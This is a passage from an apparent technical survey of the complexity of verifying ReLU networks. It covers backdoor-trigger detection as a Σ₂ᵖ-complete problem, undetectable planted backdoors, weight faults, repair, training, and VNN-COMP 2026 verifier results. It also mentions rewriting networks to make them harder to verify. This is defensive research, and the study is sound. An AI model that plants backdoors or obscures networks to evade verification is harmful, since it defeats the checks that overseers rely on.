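If the formula left by a patch is unsatisfiable, M is at most m − 1 for all values of the other inputs, so the target class always wins. If it is satisfiable, a satisfying assignment gives M = m, and the first class wins for that input.

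In one example, the two clauses are "u or v" and "u or not v", and the target score is 3/2. The patch u = 0 leaves "v" and "not v", which cannot both hold, so M is at most 1 and the patch is a trigger. The patch u = 1 satisfies both clauses, so M is 2 and the first class always wins.

A robustness verifier can test one candidate patch, but there are 2⁷² (about 5 · 10²¹) possible patches of nine pixels with 256 values each. Wurm concludes that no polynomial-time procedure can find all backdoors by calling a robustness verifier, unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. Practical methods use heuristics to search for candidate triggers.

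The problem becomes easier when one only asks whether a single trigger works on every image in a given list. Using one copy of the network per image, with the patch as a shared input, turns this into a reachability question, which is in NP for ReLU networks. For a given trigger shape and target class, the procedure in *Verifying Neural Networks Against Backdoor Attacks* (2022) returns "safe" for such a list only if no trigger succeeds on all its images. It then uses a statistical test on many lists to draw a conclusion about triggers with a high success rate.

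Wurm contrasts the Σ₂ᵖ-completeness of the patch problem with a result of Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir. They showed that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone can plant a backdoor in a network so that no efficient algorithm can tell the network from an honestly trained one. Their result concerns specially constructed networks, and it neither implies nor follows from the Σ₂ᵖ-completeness, which is a worst-case result.

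### Patch values between 0 and 1

The reduction fails if patch values can be any real numbers. At u = 1/2, the clause-counting network gives both "u" and "not u" the value 0 (false), so an attacker can avoid choosing a truth value for u.

For example, the clauses "u or v" and "not u or not v" have a solution for each value of u (v = 1 for u = 0, and v = 0 for u = 1), so no patch with values 0 and 1 is a trigger. But the patch u = 1/2 leaves only "v" and "not v", so M is at most 1, less than 3/2, and the target class always wins. Wurm suggests that this may explain why detection methods that search over continuous pixel values sometimes reconstruct triggers that nobody planted.

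Wurm left open whether the problem with real patch values is still Σ₂ᵖ-hard. It is, because a penalty for intermediate values can be added to the network. For each patch input, a few ReLU nodes compute its distance to the nearer of 0 and 1, and 6m times the sum of these distances is added to the first score. Moving a patch input by a distance t changes each literal of its variable by at most 2t, and the variable occurs at most 3m times, so M changes by at most 6mt. Rounding a patch to 0s and 1s removes a penalty at least as large as the resulting change in M, so it never raises the first score. A real trigger therefore exists exactly when a 0/1 trigger does. In the last example, the penalty at u = 1/2 is 12 · 1/2 = 6, far above the target score. By Sontag's theorem, the problem is also in Σ₂ᵖ, so it is Σ₂ᵖ-complete.

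The same penalty settles another of Wurm's open questions, about privacy. Suppose that an observer sees only outputs and tries to tell two populations of inputs apart. The outputs are indistinguishable up to δ if every output from one population is within δ of some output from the other. Wurm placed this problem in Π₂ᵖ and conjectured that it is complete. For the proof, call the first score with its penalty S(u, v), and let the network output u and

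min(w, S(u, v) + m(1 − t)),

where u and v have coordinates between 0 and 1, and w lies between 0 and m. The first population has t = 0, and its outputs are all pairs (u, w). The second has t = 1, and it produces the pair (u, m) only if some v gives S(u, v) ≥ m. The two sets of outputs are equal exactly when the formula is satisfiable for every assignment to u. Deciding that is Π₂ᵖ-complete, so the privacy problem is Π₂ᵖ-complete already for δ = 0.

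### Smaller networks with the same function

A network is minimal if no network with fewer nodes computes the same function. To prove that a network N is not minimal, one guesses a smaller network N′ and checks that it agrees with N on every input x. In 2024, Wurm used this "there exists N′ such that for all x" form to place minimality in Π₂ᵖ for piecewise linear activations. A later paper points out that the proof relies on an unstated assumption that the weights of N′ have short encodings. It is not known whether the bound holds without this assumption, or whether minimality is Π₂ᵖ-hard.

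Deleting unnecessary nodes does not always produce a minimal network. The network ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) computes x, so a single identity node can replace it, but removing either or both of its hidden nodes changes the function. Testing whether a given set of nodes can be removed without changing the function is an equivalence problem, so it is in coNP.

Myrisiotis (2026), in *The Complexity of ReLU Network Synthesis from a Parameter Multiset*, studies a version in which the instance lists the numbers available as weights and biases, so their length is bounded by the size of the instance. The task is to use these numbers to build a network that has a required behaviour and at most a given number of nodes. If the network must agree with a Boolean circuit on all 0/1 inputs, the problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete even for four nodes.

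If the network must instead agree with a given ReLU network on all real inputs, the problem is easier for any fixed number of nodes. A set of polynomially many test inputs can then distinguish any two candidates that compute different functions. Solving the problem means checking that some candidate passes all the tests, an NP condition, and that no passing candidate differs from the target on any other input, a coNP condition. It is not known whether the problem reaches the second level of the polynomial hierarchy when the number of nodes can grow.

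### Unknown weights

All these upper bounds require constant weights, but weights can change through bit flips in memory, radiation, manufacturing variation in analog chips, or rounding. In Wurm's model, each stored weight has a tolerance interval, and several edges may share one stored weight. The fault reachability problem is to decide whether some choice of weights within their tolerances and some allowed input produce an output in an unsafe region.

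When weights are unknown, the constraints are polynomial, because a weight may multiply a node value that is also unknown. For example, if two identity nodes in a row have incoming edges with the same weight θ, where 1 ≤ θ ≤ 2, then the input 1 gives the output θ², which equals 2 only when θ is the irrational number √2. With constant weights, a network of identity nodes gives only a linear program.

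Wurm proves that fault reachability is ∃ℝ-complete even for networks of identity nodes. The proof is a reduction from the range-restricted version of ETR-INV. In this version, constraints have the forms x + y = z and x · y = 1, and each variable is restricted to its own short interval between 1/2 and 2.

1. Fix the network's input at 1.
2. For each variable zᵢ, add a node vᵢ and an edge to it from the input. The weight of this edge is unknown, and its tolerance interval is the range of zᵢ. The value of vᵢ is then the weight itself.
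3. For each constraint zᵢ + zⱼ = zₖ, require vᵢ + vⱼ = vₖ in the output specification.
4. For each constraint zᵢ · zⱼ = 1, introduce a new weight q with the range of zⱼ, which two edges read. One leads from the input to a node o, so o = q. The other leads from vᵢ to a node r, so r = q · vᵢ. Require o = vⱼ and r = 1.

For example, if zᵢ = 4/5 and zⱼ = 5/4, then q and o are 5/4 and r is 1. Edges with the constant weight 1 carry all the named values to the output layer. Every value in the network is positive, so the same instance works with ReLU nodes.

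Because ETR-INV stays ∃ℝ-complete with short ranges, the problem stays hard even when the tolerances shrink like any fixed power of 1/P, where P is the number of weights. Tighter manufacturing tolerances therefore don't make the worst case easier. For ReLU networks, Wurm also proves that the opposite question, whether the network is safe for all weights within their tolerances and all allowed inputs, is ∀ℝ-complete. The proof uses the sum of the absolute values of all deviations from the required equations, and the network is defined as safe if this sum is always positive.

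Wurm compares this with work by Soltanalian in which random noise changes the weights once, before the verifier receives the network. Even then, no verifier that always answers correctly can have a polynomial expected running time, unless randomized algorithms can solve all NP problems in polynomial time. But the problem stays in NP or coNP, because the weights are known constants once the noise has been added.

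### Weights that only one edge reads

Step 4 needs two edges to read q, one to form the product and one to reveal the value of q to the output specification. Wurm did not know how hard fault reachability is when every weight belongs to a single edge and has its own tolerance interval. In that case the problem is in NP. Suppose that an edge with an unknown weight θ between l and h starts at a node with value y, and let p = θy be the value it delivers. No other constraint contains θ, so all one needs to know is that p lies between ly and hy:

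- if y ≥ 0, then ly ≤ p ≤ hy;
- if y ≤ 0, then hy ≤ p ≤ ly.

Guessing the sign of every node value and the active piece of every ReLU node leaves a linear program. If y is not 0, the program's solution gives the weight as θ = p/y.

The problem is NP-complete even for identity nodes, because the two cases together do not form a convex set. Let the weight θ lie between 1 − d and 1 + d, let the input y lie between −1 and 1, and require θy = y + d. Then (θ − 1)y = d. Since |θ − 1| ≤ d and |y| ≤ 1, y must be 1 or −1. These values can represent true and false, and the inequality a + b − c ≥ −1 then expresses the clause "a or b or not c". If only one weight of an identity network is uncertain, the problem can be solved in polynomial time with two linear programs, one for each case.

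In a fully connected layer, each weight belongs to one edge, so for ReLU networks, questions about weight faults with independent tolerances are no harder than ordinary reachability. A convolutional layer applies the same stored weights at many positions of an image, so a fault in one weight affects many edges, as in the ∃ℝ-hardness proof.

### Repair and training

Repairing a network means changing at most k of its weights so that every allowed input gives an acceptable output. A repaired weight has to work for all inputs, so the argument for single edges cannot eliminate it. Wurm places repair in Σ₂ᵖ if the new weights come from a finite list, and conjectures that it is complete for that class. The backdoor problem confirms this, because the weight of an edge from a constant node can serve as a patch value. If the new weights can be real numbers, repair is in ∃∀ℝ, the class of problems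 that reduce to statements "there exist real numbers such that for all real numbers …" about polynomials. Whether repair is complete for ∃∀ℝ is open. Schaefer and colleagues report that only a few problems are known to be complete for the higher levels of this real hierarchy.

Training replaces "for all inputs" with a finite list of data points. An instance consists of a network's layout without its weights and biases, a list of inputs with their desired outputs, and a limit on the total error. The problem is to decide whether there are weights and biases that keep the error within the limit. This is like having a copy of the network for each data point, with all copies sharing their weights, so each weight is used once per data point even if it belongs to a single edge.

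*Training Neural Networks is ∃R-complete* (Abrahamsen, Kleist and Miltzow, 2021) proves that training is ∃ℝ-complete for networks with identity activations, one hidden layer and three outputs. This holds even when all data are 0 or 1 and the error must be 0. The proof also reduces from ETR-INV, and it depends on choosing which edges the network omits. With all edges present, training an identity network is a form of linear regression, and Brand, Ganian and Rocton (2026) recall in *New Complexity-Theoretic Frontiers of Tractability for Neural Network Training* that it takes polynomial time.

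Bertschinger, Hertrich and colleagues (2023), in *Training Fully Connected Neural Networks is ∃R-Complete*, proved ∃ℝ-completeness without relying on missing edges. Their result covers training fully connected networks with two inputs, one hidden ReLU layer and two outputs, again with error 0. This is the smallest architecture for which the result is known, although the number of hidden nodes must be able to grow. Some instances with integer data can only be fitted exactly with irrational weights.

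With one output, the problem is in NP. A hidden node with outgoing weight c contributes c · ReLU(s), where s is its weighted sum. Since ReLU(λs) = λReLU(s) for λ ≥ 0, one can multiply the incoming weights and the bias by |c| and replace c with 1 or −1. One then guesses this sign for each hidden node and whether the node is active on each data point. The outputs are now linear in the remaining unknowns, so fitting the data exactly is a linear program, and minimizing the squared error is a convex quadratic program. With two outputs, a hidden node has two outgoing weights, and rescaling can remove only one of them, so the other still multiplies unknown incoming weights. It is open whether training is ∃ℝ-complete with one input and several outputs.

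Rescaling works in deeper networks too, as long as each hidden node has one outgoing edge. Brand and colleagues use it to train such networks to the exact optimum, in polynomial time if the number of nodes is constant.

The activation function and the number format also affect how hard training is. According to *Complexity of Neural Network Training and ETR* (2023), training with other activation functions, such as the exponential, is as hard as deciding existential statements about the real numbers that may use those functions. Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026), in *Why ReLU?*, limit the weights to polynomially many bits. Training a network with piecewise linear activations is then NP-complete, because one can guess the weights and evaluate the network exactly. In deep networks with polynomial activations, the values inside the network can still need exponentially many bits. Training these networks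 is at least as hard as counting the satisfying assignments of a logical formula, if the error function can depend on a single binary digit of the output.

### Quantifiers and unknowns together

The table combines the two distinctions for ReLU networks.

| Quantifiers | The unknowns are inputs | The unknowns include weights |
|---|---|---|
| There exists | Reachability: NP-complete | Fault reachability and training: ∃ℝ-complete; faults in weights that one edge reads: NP-complete |
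| For all | Interval properties, equivalence, robustness: coNP-complete | Safety under weight faults: ∀ℝ-complete |
| There exists, for all | Backdoors: Σ₂ᵖ-complete | Repair: Σ₂ᵖ-complete for weights from a finite list, in ∃∀ℝ for real weights |
| For all, there exists | Indistinguishable outputs: Π₂ᵖ-complete; vulnerability everywhere: in Π₂ᵖ | In ∀∃ℝ |

Replacing ReLU with the identity makes the first two problems in the inputs column, and the backdoor problem with real patch values, solvable in polynomial time. For backdoors, each rival class's lead over the target becomes the sum of a term that depends on the patch and a term that depends on the remaining inputs, so a linear program can find the worst remaining inputs without knowing the patch. In the weights column, fault reachability and training are ∃ℝ-complete even with identity nodes, because the products come from the weights,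 not the activation function.

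## What verifiers do with problems that are hard in the worst case

Reachability for ReLU networks is NP-complete, yet programs called complete verifiers decide many instances with millions of weights. Given enough time, a complete verifier always reaches a correct yes or no. It searches the same table of active and inactive nodes as the hand calculation in the first section, and it is practical because it can usually skip most of the rows.

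### Three kinds of complete verifier

Solvers for satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) combine a search over true/false choices with a procedure for some kind of arithmetic, here linear inequalities. Reluplex, a verifier published by Katz and colleagues in 2017, gives each ReLU node one variable for its weighted sum and one for its output, and at first ignores the equation that relates them. The simplex method finds values that satisfy all the linear constraints. If a node then has, say, the weighted sum 2 and the output 0, Reluplex corrects one of the two values and lets the simplex method adjust the rest. It splits a node into its active and inactive cases only after correcting it has failed several times, so many nodes never need a split.

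*Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) describes two later solvers in this family. Marabou 2.0 minimizes the total amount by which a candidate solution violates the ReLU equations. If the total reaches 0, the candidate is a real run of the network. NeuralSAT uses a technique from SAT solvers. When it finds a combination of node states that contradicts the constraints, it records the combination and skips all later cases that contain it.

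Mixed-integer programming leaves the search to a general-purpose solver. Suppose that a node's weighted sum s lies between L and U, with L < 0 < U. The encoding in Soltanalian (2026), *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, uses one extra variable a, which must be 0 or 1, and four inequalities:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ s, h ≤ U·a, h ≤ s − L(1 − a).

The constraints force h = s if a = 1, and h = 0 if a = 0. A node whose weighted sum cannot change sign does not need the variable a. If a may take any value between 0 and 1, eliminating it leaves h ≤ U(s − L)/(U − L), the upper edge of the triangle relaxation. Solvers usually start by dropping the requirement that a be a whole number, so their first step gives exactly that relaxation.

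Branch-and-bound verifiers also split nodes. For each partial case, they compute an upper bound on the output and discard the case if the bound is too low to meet the output specification.

### One instance through branch and bound

The small network from the first section has h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) and y = h₁ + h₂, with both inputs between 0 and 1. No such input satisfies the output specification y ≥ 5/4, because y never exceeds 1.

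As shown earlier, the triangle relaxation, with h ≤ (s + 1)/2 at each node, gives only y ≤ x₁ + 1/2, a bound that reaches 3/2 at the input (1, 1/2). The verifier runs the network on this input and gets y = 1, which is not a counterexample. (With the specification y ≥ 3/4, this run would have ended the search with a yes.) The verifier therefore has to split, and it starts with h₁.

| Nodes fixed so far | Upper bound on y | Largest value of the bound | Next step |
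|---|---|---|---|
| None | x₁ + 1/2 | 3/2 | Split on h₁ |
| h₁ inactive | (x₁ + x₂)/2 | 1 | Discard |
| h₁ active | (3x₁ − x₂)/2 | 3/2 | Split on h₂ |
| h₁ active, h₂ active | 2x₁ − 1 | 1 | Discard |
| h₁ active, h₂ inactive | x₁ − x₂ | 1 | Discard |

No cases remain, so the answer is no. The search computed five bounds, while the full table has four rows, so branch and bound saves no work on a network this small. But the single bound for "h₁ inactive" ruled out two rows. With 50 undetermined nodes, ruling out a case after three splits eliminates 2⁴⁷ rows.

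### Bounds by substitution

These bounds came from replacing each undetermined node with a straight line and then choosing the best end of each input's range, without solving a linear program. The CROWN method does this for deep networks by working backward from the output to the inputs. Most of the work is matrix multiplication, which graphics processors (GPUs) do quickly.

The verifier α,β-CROWN improves the bounds with two kinds of adjustable numbers. Take y = x − 2·ReLU(x) with −1 ≤ x ≤ 1. This is −|x|, so its maximum is 0. The node has a negative weight, so an upper bound on y needs a lower bound on ReLU(x), and αx is one for every α between 0 and 1. It follows that

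y ≤ (1 − 2α)x.

The right side can reach 1 if α is 0 or 1, but it is always 0 if α = 1/2. The verifier uses gradient methods to search for good values of α.

The numbers β add the condition imposed by a split to the bound. In the active case, x ≥ 0 and y = −x. Substitution alone ignores the condition x ≥ 0, so it would allow y = 1 at x = −1. Adding βx for some β ≥ 0 cannot lower the right side where x ≥ 0, so y ≤ (β − 1)x, and β = 1 gives the correct maximum of 0. According to Vorobyov and Ilyushin, this lets the verifier bound up to hundreds of thousands of open cases in one pass on a GPU.

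### The 2026 competition

The most recent broad comparison is in Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Thirteen tools competed on rented machines with at most one GPU. In the main track, α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of 3,373 instances (94 per cent). Vibecheck, which a team at Stony Brook University built in two months with the coding agent Claude Code, came second with 3,108.

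Almost a third of the instances involve small sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters, and α,β-CROWN solved all of these. It solved 91 per cent of the rest. The table shows where it succeeded and where most of its 209 failures occurred.

| Benchmark | Size or type of network | Time limit per instance | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 parameters | 20 seconds | 1,080 of 1,080 |
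| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 parameters | 116 seconds | 186 of 186 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million parameters | 20 minutes on average | 18 of 18 |
| Tiny ImageNet classifier | 3.6 million parameters | 100 seconds | 177 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters | 100 seconds | 160 of 200 |
| CORA image classifiers | 0.6 to 1.1 million parameters | 30 seconds on average | 152 of 180 |
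| Classifiers trained for certification | Convolutional | 6 minutes on average | 38 of 60 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 parameters | 100 seconds | 123 of 200 |

A network's size is a poor predictor of how hard it is to verify. VGG-16 has about 1,800 times as many parameters as the larger transformer, but some of its instances allow only one pixel to change. In the transformer instances, every input number can change, and the networks contain softmax and products of computed values. The transformer benchmark also excludes images for which a quick attack finds an error or simple bounds give a proof. The CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet benchmarks exclude the easy proofs too. The percentages for these benchmarks therefore measure how verifiers do on questions that simple methods leave open.

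The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer instances. This is weak evidence of an advance, because the benchmark has almost no known counterexamples that could reveal a false proof, and ACT gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks. No tool proved any property for traffic-sign classifiers with mostly binary weights. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36 of the 45 instances, and the other nine remained unresolved.

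Even tools that are complete in theory make mistakes. Ladner and colleagues count 94 incorrect answers or missing counterexamples for NeuralSAT and one for α,β-CROWN. Rounding makes some verdicts ambiguous, so the organizers rerun every claimed counterexample on a fixed reference system. If the output of that rerun misses the specification by at most 10⁻⁴, the tool still gets its points, but the organizers don't use the counterexample to refute another tool's proof.

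### Larger networks

Memory also limits how large a network verifiers can handle, since methods like CROWN normally keep all the weights on one GPU. Vorobyov and Ilyushin spread the data over two GPUs. Their largest network has 4,096 inputs, one hidden layer of 262,144 nodes, and over a billion weights. Splitting both the weights and the intermediate matrices reduced peak memory from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes per GPU. However, they only computed bounds for this network and did not search over cases. On deeper networks, this way of splitting also loosened the bounds, by several hundred units in a six-layer example.

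Their alternative splits only the stored weights and reassembles each layer when the verifier needs it. This gives the same bounds as a single GPU and cuts peak memory on wide networks by 34 to 39 per cent. They used it to obtain a complete proof for one of the CIFAR-100 classifiers in the table. During the search over cases, the α values for individual nodes took up more memory than the weights, so splitting the weights further would help little.

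Language models are far larger. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2 had about a trillion parameters in 2025, roughly 7,000 times as many as VGG-16 and 13 million times as many as the competition's larger vision transformer. For the competition's sentence classifiers, a language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the verifier checks only a small network with 128 hidden nodes that takes 30 of those numbers as input.

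### Whether worst-case hardness matters for trained networks

NP-hardness proofs build networks out of logical formulas, and nobody trains such networks for use, so the proofs may have little bearing on the networks people want to verify. The competition results give this view some support. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, searches for a counterexample, computes bounds once and stops if neither step gives an answer. It solved 46 per cent of the main track without ever splitting a node.

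Another benchmark encodes 3SAT formulas with up to 100 variables as ReLU networks. Four tools solved all 100 instances, but ordinary SAT solvers also handle formulas of this size easily, so the result is not evidence against NP-hardness.

A more precise version of the objection is that hard instances might depend on exact relationships among the weights, so that a little random noise would make them easy. The simplex method behaves this way. It can take exponentially many steps on specially built inputs, but it takes polynomial time on average after a small random change to any input. Soltanalian's theorem, mentioned earlier in connection with weight faults, rules out such a guarantee for complete verifiers of ReLU networks unless NP is contained in BPP, the class of problems that randomized algorithms solve in polynomial time with a small probability of error. In his model, an adversary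 chooses the network, and then every weight and bias receives independent Gaussian noise.

The proof needs a network whose answer survives the noise. For each clause, let l₁, l₂ and l₃ be the values of its literals, and let the network compute

(2/3)·[ReLU(l₁ − 1/2) + ReLU(l₂ − 1/2) + ReLU(l₃ − 1/2)] − ReLU((l₁ + l₂ + l₃ − 1)/3).

If k of a clause's literals are 1 and the rest are 0, the first part is k/3. For k ≥ 1, the second part subtracts (k − 1)/3, so a satisfied clause contributes 1/3 and a violated one contributes 0. Rounding inputs to 0 or 1 never lowers the total, so the maximum output is a third of the largest number of clauses that one assignment can satisfy.

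Johan Håstad proved that it is NP-hard to distinguish satisfiable formulas from those in which every assignment violates at least a tenth of the m clauses. The maximum output is m/3 for the satisfiable formulas and at most 3m/10 for the others, so a threshold halfway between these values leaves a margin of m/60 on each side. Noise with a standard deviation of 2⁻¹¹ (about 0.0005) changes the output by at most about 0.009m on average, roughly half the margin. The noise changes the answer with probability at most e^(−m/8).

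An ordinary 3SAT reduction would not be enough, because a single violated clause gives a fixed margin while the effect of the noise grows with the number of weights. Soltanalian tested networks made of up to 128 copies of a small block, measuring the noise level at which the proof's error estimate still guaranteed the answer half the time. As copies were added, this level stayed near 0.0011 when every copy contributed to the margin, but fell from 0.0012 to 0.0000085 when only one did.

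This theorem shows that noise alone doesn't make every network easy to verify. But it concerns networks that an adversary chose, and Soltanalian notes that it doesn't predict running times for trained ones. The best evidence about trained networks is the instances that α,β-CROWN, the winner of the competition, could not solve: 77 for the transformers, 40 for CIFAR-100 and 22 for the classifiers trained for certification. All of these networks were trained on images rather than built from logical formulas. A timeout after 100 seconds doesn't prove that an instance is hard, because a better algorithm may later solve it.

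Developers can also train networks to be easy to verify. The competition's certification benchmark comes from six image classifiers trained using interval bounds on their outputs. With a limit of 1,000 seconds, α,β-CROWN failed to decide robustness for only 2,994 of 60,000 test questions, or 5 per cent. The rate ranged from 1.3 to 14.3 per cent. Ladner and colleagues already describe complete verification as a bottleneck for such training.

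The low timeout rates come with lower accuracy. A CIFAR-10 classifier trained for changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value had a timeout rate of 1.3 per cent, but it classified only 57 per cent of the unchanged images correctly and was provably robust on 35 per cent. One trained for changes of up to 2/255 had a timeout rate of 6.6 per cent, classified 84 per cent correctly and was provably robust on 66 per cent. The benchmark has no ordinarily trained network for comparison, so these figures don't show how much of the ease of verification comes from the training.

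Training a network to be easier to verify also helps only those who control the training. The competition's ReluSplitter benchmark rewrites networks so that they compute the same functions with more undetermined nodes. The two leading tools solved all 120 of its original and rewritten instances, but PyRAT, which came third overall, solved only 78 per cent. A supplier could use such rewriting to make a network harder to verify without changing what it does. A guarantee about verification time therefore has to come from a known restriction on the network, such as a small number of undetermined nodes.

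### Which questions an existing solver can take

Some new questions require only a new front end, the part of a program that translates a question into the solver's input format. Wurm points out that a solver for network equivalence can also check non-interference if the front end builds two copies of the network that share their public inputs and have separate secret ones. Monotonicity and counterfactual fairness also reduce to questions that existing solvers accept. In 2026 the competition introduced a specification format that can refer to several networks, or to one network several times. On 50 monotonicity questions about collision avoidance networks, four tools found a counterexample every time.

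Exact non-interference is usually too strict, as Wurm notes, because a trained network's output nearly always depends at least slightly on a secret input. One can instead require that changing only the secret inputs moves each output by at most δ. This is still a single "for all" statement, so the same front end works with a different output specification.

Backdoor detection needs an outer search around the solver. When the patch values come from a finite list, one can proceed as follows:

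1. Start with a short list of images.
2. Use the solver to find a patch that produces the target class on every image in the list. If there is none, the network has no trigger of this shape.
3. Use the solver to check whether the patch works on all allowed images. If it does, it is a trigger.
4. Otherwise, add the solver's counterexample to the list and return to step 2.

Each round eliminates at least one patch, so the search ends, but it may take exponentially many rounds, as expected for a Σ₂ᵖ-complete problem.

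Branch and bound can handle networks with curved activations if the specification leaves some margin. The solver splits the range of a node's weighted sum into intervals and encloses the curve between straight lines on each. In the competition, α,β-CROWN solved 68 of 69 instances from a power-grid benchmark whose networks contain sigmoids, squares and trigonometric functions. This method may never finish on the instances in the ∃ℝ-hardness proofs, because they use exact equations between outputs and the lines approach the curve without matching it.

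Verifying a network against faults in its weights requires different tools when several edges share a weight. The problem is then ∃ℝ-complete, so Wurm concludes that no polynomial-size mixed-integer linear program can express it unless NP = ∃ℝ. Wurm instead recommends methods from polynomial optimization, such as semidefinite relaxations or branch and bound over intervals of weights. If each uncertain weight belongs to a single edge, a mixed-integer solver is still enough, with one more binary variable for the sign of each node value that an uncertain weight multiplies.
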